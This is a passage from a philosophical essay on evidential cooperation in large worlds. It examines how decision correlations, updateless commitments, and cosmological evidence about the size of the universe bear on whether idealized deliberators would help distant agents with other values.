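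He also argues that correlations between decisions are fragile. The same fact might change your mind one day and not the next, depending on your mood or on who told you. But such influences would also weaken your correlation with like-minded agents. Because ECL depends on the ratio of the two correlations, fragility counts against it only if it weakens r_other proportionally more than r_same.

Buhler suggests in a footnote that even if very few of the agents linked to you have different values, the gains from trade could be large if the total number of agents is enormous or infinite. But the losses would be large too. If linked agents with your values outnumber those with other values by a thousand to one, helping is worthwhile only when the benefit of each act of help is more than a thousand times the loss, however big the world is.

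His main practical argument is that you couldn't find out what your linked agents value without extremely detailed simulations, which might use more resources than you would gain from cooperating. So he thinks you would probably do better to pursue your own goals. This argument is weaker for idealized deliberators, who have far more time and computing power, though they would still have to decide how much of their resources to devote to the question.

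Finnveden considers the ratio for two groups that have both discussed ECL. One group mainly wants the future to contain as much good as possible, and the other mainly wants to prevent suffering. When someone in the first group helps the second, this is evidence that distant members of her own group do the same, and also that distant members of the second group help hers. Finnveden asks how much weaker the second piece of evidence is than the first.

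Finnveden sees a good argument that your choices are at least as good evidence about people with other values as about people who share yours. The case for ECL is almost the same whichever group you belong to, so your response to it should be equally good evidence about both. But your choice may be especially good evidence about people who are like you in certain important ways, and sharing your values may be one of them. Overall, Finnveden guesses that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with other values as about people with his own, and that he should therefore care at least 10% as much about their values. In the worked case this lower bound is the break-even point, since 10% of 0.5 is 0.05. He thinks the difference is probably not huge, which would put r_other comfortably above the threshold, but he is quite uncertain. He considers it less likely that people's choices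 correlate with those of distant AIs.

Dividing r_same into two parts makes the disagreement easier to assess. The first part comes from reasoning that everyone who considers ECL has in common, and the second from whatever only like-minded agents share. Only the first part contributes to r_other. In the worked case, helping is not worthwhile if the second part is at least nine times the first.

The second part could be large if deliberators' choices depend on their feelings about their causes. A suffering reducer may find it unbearable to spend resources on art while anyone is in pain, and so may look harder for flaws in ECL. Others who share her values will tend to do the same, but the art lover won't. If her decision depends instead on whether she finds the argument about copies convincing, most of the correlation should extend to agents with other values. Different values can also lead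 to different choices among people who reason dispassionately, as in the earlier example of the majority and the minority. The two sides' choices would correlate only if both sides chose a general policy before working out what it meant for them.

### Whether deliberators could correct a mistaken estimate

Suppose two deliberators have heard all these arguments and still disagree about r_other. If one of them is wrong, more thought might reveal the mistake. But they may have nothing to check their estimates against, because the estimates are about what would follow from each of several choices, and a deliberator makes only one.

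Two computer programs, Alice and Bob, are about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's code, but neither can fully work out what the other will do. Alice notices that the two programs have a similar structure, so she thinks they will probably make the same choice. She has to consider what Bob would do if she cooperated and what he would do if she defected, even though one of these cases is mathematically impossible because each program's output is already determined.

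Reasoners learn to predict mathematical facts by finding out which of their methods give correct answers. They get less feedback on conditional predictions about such facts. Someone who predicts that you will be late if you take the train can't check her prediction if you drive. So two powerful reasoners might come to agree on every mathematical fact they can check and still use methods that give different answers about what would follow if a program did something it never does.

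Suppose Alice is considering a commitment that she thinks might encourage Bob to cooperate. Her methods, which have worked well on other problems, suggest that it would make him more likely to defect, so she doesn't make it. Bob's methods suggest that he would have responded by cooperating, so he is surprised by her decision, and they fail to cooperate. Neither prediction was tested, because Alice never made the commitment. Neither of them therefore has any reason to revise their methods, and they could go on missing the same opportunity indefinitely.

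Talking might not help deliberators cooperate. Alice could tell Bob that she will cooperate if he says "coconut". Bob now knows that her program produces that sentence, but he still has to use his own methods to work out what it would do if he said the word. The same problem arises in logical induction, a mathematical model of a reasoner that learns to predict facts it hasn't yet proved. With unlucky starting assumptions, the reasoner can keep failing to cooperate forever, even as its beliefs about actual mathematics become arbitrarily accurate.

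There are several reasons to hope that capable reasoners would agree anyway:

- A fairly small set of methods may be by far the most efficient way to predict how programs behave. Every powerful reasoner might then find these methods and use them for conditional questions too. They would almost certainly agree that a near-copy will do the same as the original.
- Reasoners could occasionally choose at random. If Alice cooperated by chance and saw Bob respond well, she would learn that her prediction had been wrong. But random choices have costs, and they can disrupt cooperation that is already working.
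- Alice and Bob could pool everything they have learned and derive a single set of methods from it, though they would first have to agree that this was a good idea.
- Groups whose members predict one another in compatible ways may do better and outlast others. This would mostly reward them for cooperating with neighbours, however, and the same methods may not work for agents they can never meet.

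The difficulty is worse in ECL. Alice can see what Bob does, but a deliberator will never see what a distant civilization does, even when the condition in her prediction comes true. However often she chooses to help, she gets no feedback on r_other. Random choices are therefore useful only for learning about similar agents nearby. The first reason for hope is the best one for ECL because it doesn't require contact, but it is strongest for near-copies. Deliberators need to agree about the harder case of strangers with different values.

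Oesterheld is more optimistic. He thinks that how one's decisions correlate with others' follows from a full account of how to choose and of how a reasoner that is itself part of the world should form beliefs about it. He says this account probably depends on prior beliefs, but that calling it correct still makes more sense than calling Kant's maxims correct. He also points out that people judge correlations well in ordinary life. If a friend hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand, you can predict that someone who hurts his left arm will bandage it with his right hand rather than bandage your friend.

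Ordinary judgments like this are reliable partly because people often see what the second person does. Oesterheld's example therefore shows that people can learn correlations when they have feedback, which they lack with distant agents. If the correct solution does depend on priors, deliberators with different priors might each apply it properly and still reach different values of r_other. Buhler assumes that links between decisions are objective facts, but says his conclusions would be the same if they weren't. That may be true of his advice to individuals, but the assumption matters more for convergence. If there is no fact about r_other, two deliberators could disagree about it forever without either being mistaken.

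However, they would not need to agree exactly. In the worked case, a deliberator who puts r_other at 0.08 and one who puts it at 0.4 will both help. Disagreement matters when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and can then affect both. If the more optimistic deliberator learns that many agents with other values put r_other below 0.05, her own r_other falls, as the minority's did once it expected the majority to decline.

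### Negative correlations

So far r_other has been small but positive. If it were negative, the deliberator's helping would be evidence that distant agents are less likely to help, and she would lose even if helping required no sacrifice.

Oesterheld thinks distant agents' decisions are unlikely to be negatively correlated. Suppose you believe that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL decide to cooperate, and you learn that one agent picked at random does. You would probably raise your estimate a little. If that agent's decision were negatively correlated with the others', you would have to lower it. Some eccentric agents may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but evolution would seldom favour this.

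An agent might instead try to make her choice negatively correlated with the others', so that they would all cooperate when she defected. Oesterheld argues that this wouldn't work. She would have to find out what the others were going to do and commit to doing the opposite, which would require her to cooperate whenever they defected. She couldn't make that commitment and then defect anyway, which he compares to committing to output the 100th digit of π and then outputting 6 to make the digit a 6. The plan would also gain her nothing, because she could simply defect if her choice wasn't correlated with the others' to begin with, and if it was, they would try the same thing and she should expect more defection.

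There is also a mathematical limit on how negative correlations can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing, so three agents can't all be opposites. Oesterheld generalizes this by counting each agent's choice as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The covariance of two choices measures how far they vary together, and here it lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Among n agents, the average covariance over all pairs can't be lower than

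−1 / (4(n − 1)).

This is because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative. That variance is the sum of the n individual variances, each at most 1/4, plus n(n − 1) times the average covariance. An average covariance below the limit would make this sum negative.

For a billion agents, the average covariance between their choices can be no lower than about −1 in 4 billion. If each agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, an average agent's cooperation can lower the expected number of other cooperators by at most one, but with positive correlations it could raise that number by almost a billion. Oesterheld sees this as a possible reason to act as if the correlations were positive, since little is at stake if they are negative on average. He adds that the argument depends on how likely one thinks different covariances are, and that it may not work at all.

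The limit protects ECL less than it appears to, because it applies to the average over all agents, while the cooperation condition treats correlations with agents who share the deliberator's values separately from correlations with those who don't. For example, there could be two camps of half a billion agents, each with its own values, where everyone in a camp makes the same choice and the two camps always make opposite choices. Then r_same is 1 and r_other is −1, and the average covariance is exactly at Oesterheld's limit, so his result permits this case. With b at 10 and c at 1, a deliberator who helped would lose 5 billion from the other camp's not helping and another half billion from her own camp's sacrifices.

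So the case against a negative r_other has to rest on Oesterheld's other argument, which applies equally well between camps. If you learned that an art lover had accepted ECL, you would have no reason to think that suffering reducers are less likely to accept it. A negative r_other would require a process that systematically turns one side against an idea because the other side likes it. This sometimes happens between political rivals on Earth, but it is hard to see how it could happen between civilizations that know nothing of each other.

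### How idealizing would change the correlations

Careful reflection should remove many of the accidents that make similar people decide differently. Suppose each deliberator has a probability e of making a mistake and choosing the opposite of what she would choose if she reasoned perfectly. If mistakes are independent, and each choice is equally likely before anyone deliberates, the correlation between two deliberators' choices is the correlation without mistakes multiplied by (1 − 2e)². Cutting the error rate from 30% to 5% raises this multiplier from 0.16 to 0.81, which makes the correlation about five times as strong.

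But removing random error strengthens r_same and r_other by the same factor. If they would be 1 and 0.08 without error, they are 0.16 and about 0.013 at the higher error rate and 0.81 and about 0.065 at the lower one. r_other is always 8% of r_same, which is too low for helping to be worthwhile in the worked case. Removing random error would therefore answer Buhler's worry about moods but not DiGiovanni's about values.

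Idealization could improve the ratio by removing errors that depend on people's values. For example, suffering reducers might reject ECL partly because they can't bear to support other causes, while art lovers have no such difficulty. Time and impartial advice might help both groups judge the argument on its merits, so that more of the correlation would come from reasoning they share. This is probably the best reason to expect choices to be more correlated across different values among idealized deliberators than among people now.

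Other effects of idealizing could weaken the correlation. A more capable mind may use more methods and draw finer distinctions, which gives it more ways to differ from other capable minds. It may also learn so much about distant agents that its own choice gives it little further evidence about theirs. Deliberators who follow different reflection procedures might give the same arguments different weight, so each deliberator's choice would correlate mainly with the choices of agents who followed a similar procedure.

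That last effect wouldn't necessarily count against ECL. If people with all kinds of values used each procedure, a deliberator who correlated mainly with users of her own procedure would still correlate with agents who hold many different values, and r_other could be close to r_same. But if deliberators choose the procedures that seem best by their own values, as some proposals for idealizing allow, those who use the same procedure will tend to share the same values. Much of the correlation between agents with different values could then disappear, even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

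## What learning more does to the case for cooperating

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a deliberator uses her own choice as evidence about what distant agents do. This evidence is useful only while she doesn't already know what they do, and idealized deliberators know much more than people do now.

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a version of the donation game in which the players reply by postcard. You have written C, for cooperate, on yours and taken it to the post office. The staff have bet on these games for years and can predict the replies almost perfectly. A staff member tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, then hands back your card in case you want to change it.

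With one other cooperator, you get $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. An hour ago your reply was evidence about the other players, but the prediction is so much more reliable that your reply now adds almost no further evidence about them. The evidential correlation falls to about zero, so an evidentialist has the same reason to defect as a causalist. A prediction of more cooperators would not have given you a reason to cooperate either, because defecting pays $5 more however many of the others cooperate.

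The staff told the other players much the same thing, and most of them defected when they heard it. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", because each player could profit individually from the prediction but the group would have done better without it.

### How much a deliberator can afford to know

A deliberator with enough computing power could simulate distant civilizations and count how many help. If she learned what every distant agent does, both of her correlations would be zero and she would have no evidential reason to help. Michael Smith's fully rational adviser, who has every relevant true belief, is in this position. Deliberators in procedures that require full information may therefore converge on not helping, whether they favour causal or evidential decision theory.

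With less complete information, it matters which agents she has learned about. Suppose she treats her own choice as one more observation of how agents of a given kind decide, with the same weight as observing a random one of them. In a standard statistical model, a correlation of 1/k then falls to 1/(k + m) after she has observed m of them. In the worked case, r_other starts at 1/5 and r_same at 1/2, with a billion agents of each kind.

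| Agents she has observed | r_other | r_same | Gain from helping | Loss from helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 billion | about 500 million |
| 1,000 with other values | 0.001 | 0.5 | 10 million | about 500 million |
| 1,000 of each kind | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 million | about 1 million |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she learns equally about both kinds of agent, both correlations become very weak, but helping is still worthwhile because the world is so large. If she learns only about agents with other values, 16 observations are enough to push r_other below the threshold of 0.05. This assumes that observing one kind of agent tells her nothing about the other. If both kinds reason in similar ways, each observation weakens both correlations.

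*When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (Finnveden, 2023) describes a case where learning what someone else chose does little to weaken the case for cooperating. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person paid. (To start the game, one player picked at random gets an answer chosen by a coin toss.) Alice has Carol on her right and Bob on her left. Her choice tells her little about Carol, whose choice she has probably seen, but it is still evidence about Bob, the only person who can send her money. If her paying makes Bob more than 10 percentage points likelier to pay, she should pay. So a deliberator can still have reason to cooperate when she knows a good deal about the agents she would help, provided she remains uncertain about those who might help her.

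Evidence about how strongly choices are correlated also differs from evidence about the choices themselves, such as the postal worker's prediction. That prediction lowers the estimated correlation whatever it is, whereas evidence about the correlation can raise or lower the estimate but doesn't change it on average. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and both can check whether their correlation is 0.5 or 0.1. If the two values are equally likely, paying without checking has an expected loss of 10 cents. Checking, and paying only if the correlation is 0.5, has an expected gain of 25 cents minus the cost of checking.

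If checking takes little enough effort, Alice and Bob will both check even if they initially disagree about what they will find. This is a hopeful result for convergence, but it requires evidence that would settle the matter, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that any exists for distant agents. A deliberator would also have to study how other civilizations reason without learning what they decide. That may be difficult, because someone who understands exactly how an agent thinks about ECL is already close to predicting its decision.

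Finnveden assumes that nobody observes or predicts anyone else's choice, so his general results do not cover civilizations that simulate one another. A deliberator who expects to be simulated may have a reason to help even after simulating the others, but helping for that reason is acausal trade rather than ECL.

### Committing before learning

The players at the post office would have done better if they had all decided beforehand to ignore the prediction. Oesterheld explains the general idea with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks you for the $100.

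Paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying on tails was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so you would have wanted to commit to it. Oesterheld thinks you should commit even after the coin has landed, as long as you don't know the result.

An updateless agent pays even though she never committed to paying, because she follows the policy she would have wanted to commit to before learning her present information. She still uses what she learns. If an apple tastes foul, she throws it away, because she would have decided in advance to throw away foul apples. Her choices differ from an ordinary agent's only in unusual cases, where what she would do after learning one thing affects what she should expect if she learns something else instead.

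If all twenty players were updateless, they could cooperate no matter what the postal workers told them. The postal workers would then predict 19 other cooperators, and each player would get $38. An evidentialist has reason to adopt this policy if, before she hears the prediction, her correlation with the others is above roughly 0.13.

A deliberator considering ECL could likewise commit to helping before she simulates anyone. In the worked case she would expect a net gain of about 1.5 billion if her decision to commit correlates with other agents' decisions as strongly as her decision to help did. She could then learn anything about distant civilizations without losing her reason to help.

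### The price of an early commitment

Someone who commits before learning may later find she is among those who lose. In Oesterheld's example of the remote-controlled cake maker, agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each will get two buttons that control a distant machine, and each can press only one. One button sends cake to the person who presses it, and the other sends 20% more cake to the other agent. The machine makes a single flavour, but they won't learn which until they get the buttons. Their thinking on questions like this is perfectly correlated.

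Suppose the flavours are equally likely, pressing the button for oneself delivers one portion, and a portion is worth 2 to an agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to one who doesn't. The policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Strawberry: agent 1, agent 2 | Vanilla: agent 1, agent 2 | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to herself | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.8 |
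| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4, 0 | 0, 4.4 | 2.2 |

On the first day, both agents should commit to the last policy. On the second day, they learn that the machine makes vanilla cake, so agent 1 has to send all of it to agent 2. Agent 1 gets nothing, when she could have had 1 by acting in her own interest, or 1.2 if they had reached a new compromise that day. The commitment was good for her when she made it, but now she would prefer to be free of it.

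Oesterheld doubts that ECL would often lead to such regrets. To learn that a compromise is bad for her overall, a deliberator would need broad and reliable knowledge of what distant agents can do and whom they can help. Bad news about her own region would not be enough, since things might be different elsewhere. This is a good reply for people today, but a weaker one for idealized deliberators, who may acquire that knowledge.

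The earlier example of the majority and the minority shows what happens if they do. The nine billion in the majority expected to lose by helping the one billion in the minority, so nobody helped. Suppose instead that nobody yet knows which values are more common, and everyone thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Helping then brings an expected gain of 10 billion (the average of 2 and 18) and an expected loss of 2.5 billion (the average of 4.5 and 0.5), so both sides should commit to it. If they commit before they learn who is in the majority, everyone helps, and the majority has a net loss of 2.5 billion. But nobody helps if they learn first and act on what they know.

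Two deliberators with the same values, the same decision theory and, in the end, the same information could therefore still act differently because one committed earlier. A deliberator can commit early under Christiano's reflection procedure, because she decides what to learn and when, but not under a procedure that supplies full information at the start.

### Whose prior, and from when

Updatelessness may not remove this dependence on order. An updateless agent asks what she would have committed to, whether or not she did, so a member of the majority who learned her position first could still reason as if she didn't know it. But she has to choose an earlier state of knowledge to reason from, and she may never have been uncertain about her position.

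A commenter on DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) raises a problem for someone who resolves to act on the beliefs he holds in 2024. When the time comes to act, he could reason that if he had known about updatelessness at fifteen, he would have resolved to act on the beliefs he held then. He could treat the fact that he didn't as a historical accident and act as if he had. The idea of updatelessness doesn't determine whether he should follow his 2024 self or his fifteen-year-old self.

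Deliberators who step back to the same moment may also have had different beliefs then. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy if the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101. If the coin may be biased, someone who gave heads 5% should pay, and someone who gave it 0.5% should not. Shared evidence usually brings people closer to agreement, but these two disagree about paying even after both learn that the coin landed tails, because each still weighs heads and tails by her original probabilities.

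An evidentialist who commits also fixes which agents she will help. Finnveden imagines Alice and Bob each choosing an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which each player can pay $1 to give the other $10. One agent always defects. The other is updateless, and its choices are almost perfectly correlated with those of the updateless agent that Bob might choose. Alice thinks Bob is 50% likely to choose that agent, but her own choice of agent gives her no evidence about his. Her updateless agent would cooperate, for an expected gain of $4. But Alice does better by choosing the defector, which saves her $1 without making Bob's agent any less likely to pay. Finnveden concludes that an evidentialist wants her successor to help the agents she was correlated with when she chose it, rather than those it is correlated with later. Evidentialists who commit at different times may therefore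 commit to helping different groups.

Ignorance of mathematics raises the same issue as ignorance of a coin toss. Omega could replace the toss with whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit has a reason to commit to paying, and perhaps a reason not to calculate it before committing. But she also needs mathematics to understand the world and pursue her aims. Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that this trade-off between learning and keeping the benefits of ignorance is fundamental. A deliberator can't avoid it by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, since that choice would depend on what she had learned.

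An idealized deliberator could be updateless about some facts and not others, and there are endlessly many ways to choose which. Soto's personal judgment is that it's less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs would converge on the same degree of updatelessness. His reasons apply to other idealized deliberators too, since each one's choice will depend on what it already believes about which information is safe to learn.

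### Possibilities that nobody had considered

A commitment can also go wrong because the person who made it failed to think of something. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. She loses nothing if the opponent swerves and she drives on, 1 if she swerves after the opponent drives on, and 10 if they crash.

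If Alice commits to driving on whatever happens, a normal opponent will foresee it and swerve. But a crazy opponent will drive on regardless, and they will crash. Her commitment is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of a crazy opponent is below 10%. Suppose she commits without ever having thought of crazy opponents, and then sees her opponent drive on.

A "closed-minded" Alice keeps to her commitment and drives on too. An "open-minded" Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, if she had thought of them. If her answer is 50%, driving on had an expected loss of 5 and swerving a loss of 1, so she swerves. She remains updateless, because she is still using a prior, now corrected, to choose the best policy from the starting point.

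Open-mindedness also has a drawback, because opponents can exploit it. A normal opponent who foresees how Alice will react can deliberately drive on to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then loses 1 against an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can be both optimal by the corrected prior and safe from such exploitation. They prefer the optimal policy. A reader objected that being able to revoke a commitment gives up value. The reply in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* was that the agent loses no expected value by the standard that matters, which is the prior she now thinks she should have started with.

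Exploitation is less of a worry in ECL because distant agents can't see a deliberator's commitments or show her anything to change her mind. So open-mindedness looks like a good way to bring the policies of early and late committers closer together. Someone who commits to helping every kind of agent she can think of, and later thinks of many more, could revise her policy as if she had known about them from the start. If deliberators came to consider the same possibilities and used the same principles for setting priors, many differences due to early ignorance would disappear.

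But some differences between deliberators would remain. Macé and colleagues do not say how priors should be set, and an open-minded agent revises her prior only when she thinks of new possibilities. If she had already considered that she might be in the majority, finding out that she is would not change her policy. A deliberator who knew from the start that she was in the majority would still follow a different policy. Each deliberator's past actions also limit which policies she can switch to, and she may not be able to recover resources she spent under a mistaken commitment.

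### Whether reflection should simply update

Deliberators could avoid all these choices about priors by acting on everything they know. DiGiovanni defends a version of evidential decision theory that updates this way, even on information about one's own place in the world. In counterfactual mugging, the case for updating is that once you know the coin landed tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. A less informed version of you would have wanted you to pay, but idealization normally means trusting the better-informed view.

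The usual reply is that an agent who updates will foresee her own behaviour and want to prevent it. Before the toss, she too thinks that a policy of paying is worth $4,950, but she knows that she won't pay if the coin lands tails, so she will bind herself to pay if she can. DiGiovanni's side can accept this without becoming updateless, because it may be rational to bind yourself before the toss and also rational not to pay if you didn't. Causalists say much the same about cooperating with future copies.

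This defence may be right about what is rational, but the order of learning and committing still matters. Evidentialists who update will commit to helping if they see the relevant information coming and can bind themselves. Others will learn it first and have no reason left to help. Evidentialists would agree more often if none of them could make commitments, since the timing of learning would no longer lead those with the same values and information to different choices. But with full information, they would all decline to help.

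Deliberators can therefore diverge just because they learn and commit in different orders, even if they all reject causal decision theory and agree about the correlations. A reflection procedure could prevent this by specifying what they all know when they commit. But many specifications are reasonable, and the designer's choice among them could determine whether the deliberators end up practising ECL.

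## How the size and contents of the universe matter

Helping distant agents can be worthwhile only if they exist. Whether they exist is a question of fact, so idealized deliberators are more likely to agree about it than about decision theory, but they will have to answer it without observing the regions where these agents would live.

### Routes to a large world

Some reasons to think that the world is large assume much more than others. The one that assumes least is that space continues beyond the region we can observe, which extends about 46 billion light-years in every direction. Light from further away hasn't had time to reach us, and nothing suggests that space ends there. If space is infinite, with the same laws and a similar mixture of matter throughout, it contains infinitely many civilizations as long as life has any chance of arising in a region like ours. Oesterheld considers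 infinite space perhaps the least extraordinary hypothesis, and quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called it the simplest and most popular model. A finite universe could also contain many civilizations if it went through endless cycles of expansion and collapse.

Eternal inflation requires more assumptions. Most cosmologists think the very early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion. In the eternal version, inflation stops in some places and continues in others, so it keeps producing new "bubble" universes. These may differ in their particles, their physical constants and even their number of dimensions, so it is hard to say whether most of them have inhabitants or what those inhabitants would be like.

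The Everett interpretation, on which the universe splits into branches, assumes that quantum mechanics describes everything that happens, including measurements. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted it. Modal realism goes furthest, holding that every possible world exists in the same way as ours. Some people find it an elegant solution to philosophical problems, but physicists rarely discuss it, and it is hard to see what observation could count against it.

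These hypotheses also imply different populations. In the worked case, with r_same at 0.5 and r_other at 0.2, helping is worthwhile in a large world only if agents with other values outnumber one for every four like-minded agents. An infinite space would contain every kind of civilization that our laws of physics allow. Everett branches that split from ours last week contain near-copies of us, so they add mostly to n_same. If such branches were the only other worlds, and nine in ten of their inhabitants shared the deliberator's values, she should decline to help however many there were.

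### How many agents are enough

With n distant agents of each kind, the cooperation condition becomes

n > c / (r_other × b − r_same × c)

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. Otherwise no number of agents is enough. In the worked case the right-hand side is about 0.67, so one agent of each kind will do. But correlations with strangers in other galaxies could be far weaker. If both are one in a million, with b still 10 and c still 1, each value system needs more than about 111,000 holders.

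| Holders of each value system | Gain from helping | Loss from helping | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.001 | 0.01 |
| 111,000 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 1 million | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1,001 | about 10 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | about 1 million | about 10 |

Well above the threshold, the gain levels off at ten times the loss. Two deliberators who agree about the correlations will therefore both help, even if one thinks there are a billion agents of each kind and the other thinks there are a trillion.

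The threshold rises as the correlations approach the break-even ratio. If r_same is one in a million and r_other is 0.11 in a million, each value system needs more than 10 million holders. If r_other is 0.1 in a million, even infinitely many holders would not be enough.

The number of civilizations needed also depends on who makes the decisions. A planet of ten billion people who each decide for themselves could supply all the holders required. But an idealized civilization that sets its policy collectively makes only one decision, so each side would need more than 111,000 such civilizations. Nobody has yet found even one other civilization, so the case for that many depends largely on how far space extends beyond what we can see.

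### What the curvature of space shows

Space can be curved, and its curvature is a clue to whether it is infinite. If the curvature is positive ("closed"), space curves back on itself, like the surface of a sphere, and has a finite volume. If the curvature is zero ("flat") or negative ("open"), the simplest shapes are infinite. Cosmologists use a number called Ω_K to describe how much curvature contributes to the present expansion of the universe. By convention, Ω_K is positive for an open universe and negative for a closed one.

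The latest measurements put Ω_K very close to zero. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies and gas at different distances, which reveals how fast the universe expanded at different times. In *DESI DR2 Results IV*, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) combined DESI data with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can observe, and found Ω_K to be 0.0021 ± 0.0011. Adding observations of exploding stars gave 0.0022 ± 0.0010. Both estimates are about two standard errors from zero, in the direction of an open universe. If space were exactly flat, chance would produce a deviation that large about one time in twenty.

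In *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy*, Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) used more detailed data on how galaxies cluster and found a stronger hint of an open universe, 0.0030 ± 0.0011. But when they added data on exploding stars and allowed dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, to change over time, the estimate fell to 0.0017 ± 0.0013. The hint also depends on how one analyses the microwave background. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports a deviation from flatness of about 2.4 standard errors, which falls below two when those data are treated differently.

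Without DESI, measurements of the microwave background slightly favor a closed universe. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which includes measurements of how matter bends this light, gives a curvature parameter of −0.0048 ± 0.0048. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that earlier microwave data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, had also suggested a closed universe. So there is fairly good evidence that space is nearly flat, but only weak evidence about which way it curves, if it does.

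Space could be nearly flat and still finite. A margin of error that includes zero curvature also includes slight positive curvatures, which would make space finite. If Ω_K were −0.001, space would have roughly 4,000 times the volume of the region we can observe. With one civilization per observable volume, there would be about 4,000 civilizations, which is plenty for the worked case but far too few when the correlations are one in a million. Since −0.001 is nearly three standard errors from the combined estimate of Adame and colleagues, a positively curved space would probably be larger still.

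Even a flat or open space can be finite if it joins up with itself, like a video game in which a character who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left. *The Topology of the Universe* (2026) describes the search for traces of such shapes in the microwave background. The search works best if space is not much larger than the region we can see, because the traces disappear when the path back to the starting point is too long. Curvature also need not be the same everywhere, and space could look flat in our region but be curved on a larger scale.

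Confirming that space is slightly open would not settle whether it is infinite. Chudaykin and colleagues discuss one history in which our universe formed as a bubble and is infinite inside. On some assumptions about bubbles, physicists had predicted an Ω_K between 0.0004 and 0.02. Current estimates fall inside that range, but it is so wide that this only weakly supports the bubble history. In another history, the universe began as a small, finite space that joined up with itself, and inflation was too short to hide its original openness. Both histories lead to a slightly open universe, but only the bubble has to contain infinitely many civilizations. If inflation lasted long enough, it erased every trace of the original shape that deliberators could look for.

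Deliberators with identical data could still disagree about whether space is exactly flat. In 2011, the cosmologists Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk calculated the probability that it is, using two different prior distributions for its curvature. One gave 98.6% and the other 46.2%. Better measurements will bring deliberators closer to agreement on space's approximate curvature, but they can never distinguish exact flatness from a small enough curvature.

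Indirect evidence may help more. If a theory passes every test within the observable region and implies that much more exists beyond that region, its success is a reason to believe in the rest. Deliberators could still disagree about how far to trust the theory where nobody can test it, or how much its simplicity should count.

### Acting as if the world is large

They may not need to settle such disagreements before deciding whether to help. Oesterheld argues that a deliberator who is unsure whether other civilizations exist should give more weight to the possibility that many do, because her decision matters more if it correlates with many others. He uses a probability of 50% as an example, but much lower probabilities can be enough.

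Suppose a deliberator thinks that she either is alone or shares the world with a billion agents of each kind, and that both correlations are one in a million. Helping brings her a net loss of 1 if she is alone and a net gain of about 9,000 if she isn't, so she should help if she gives the large world a probability above about 1 in 9,000. With the stronger correlations of the worked case, the threshold is about 1 in 1.5 billion.

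Current cosmology doesn't justify being 99.99% sure that the world is small, so two well-informed deliberators could disagree sharply about its size and still both help. Disagreement about size is therefore a less serious obstacle to convergence than disagreement about decision theory or the correlations. Average utilitarians, however, may instead have reason to act as if the world is small. The large world also dominates the calculation whether the correlations favour helping or declining.

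### Anthropic reasoning

A deliberator might also treat her own existence as evidence about the size of the world. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to how many observers in her position it implies. If she first thought that a world with a thousand such observers and a world with a million were equally likely, she should now favour the larger by 1,000 to 1. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of whatever group of observers exists. Both worlds contain observers, so her existence alone does not change the odds.

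The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to the self-indication assumption with the example of a presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories because one implies vastly more observers and must therefore be right. The assumption can also lead evidential decision theory (EDT) to recommend bets you would have rejected beforehand. Suppose that a fair coin toss creates one copy of you on heads and two on tails. Each copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and cares about the copies' total winnings. Before the toss, you would want them to pay up to 67 cents. But a copy who follows EDT and accepts the self-indication assumption will pay up to 80 cents. She counts the extra copy twice, because it raises her probability of tails to two thirds and also doubles the winnings she expects if the coin landed tails, since both copies choose alike. If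 she accepts the self-sampling assumption instead, she will pay up to 67 cents, the same as you wanted before the toss.

An evidentialist who accepts the self-indication assumption counts the size of large worlds twice. In the example with a billion agents of each kind and correlations of one in a million, the prior probability of a large world that she needs in order to help falls from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 18 trillion. This changes the choice only of someone whose prior lies between the two figures, so most evidentialists could disagree about anthropic reasoning and still agree about whether to help.

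### Infinite worlds

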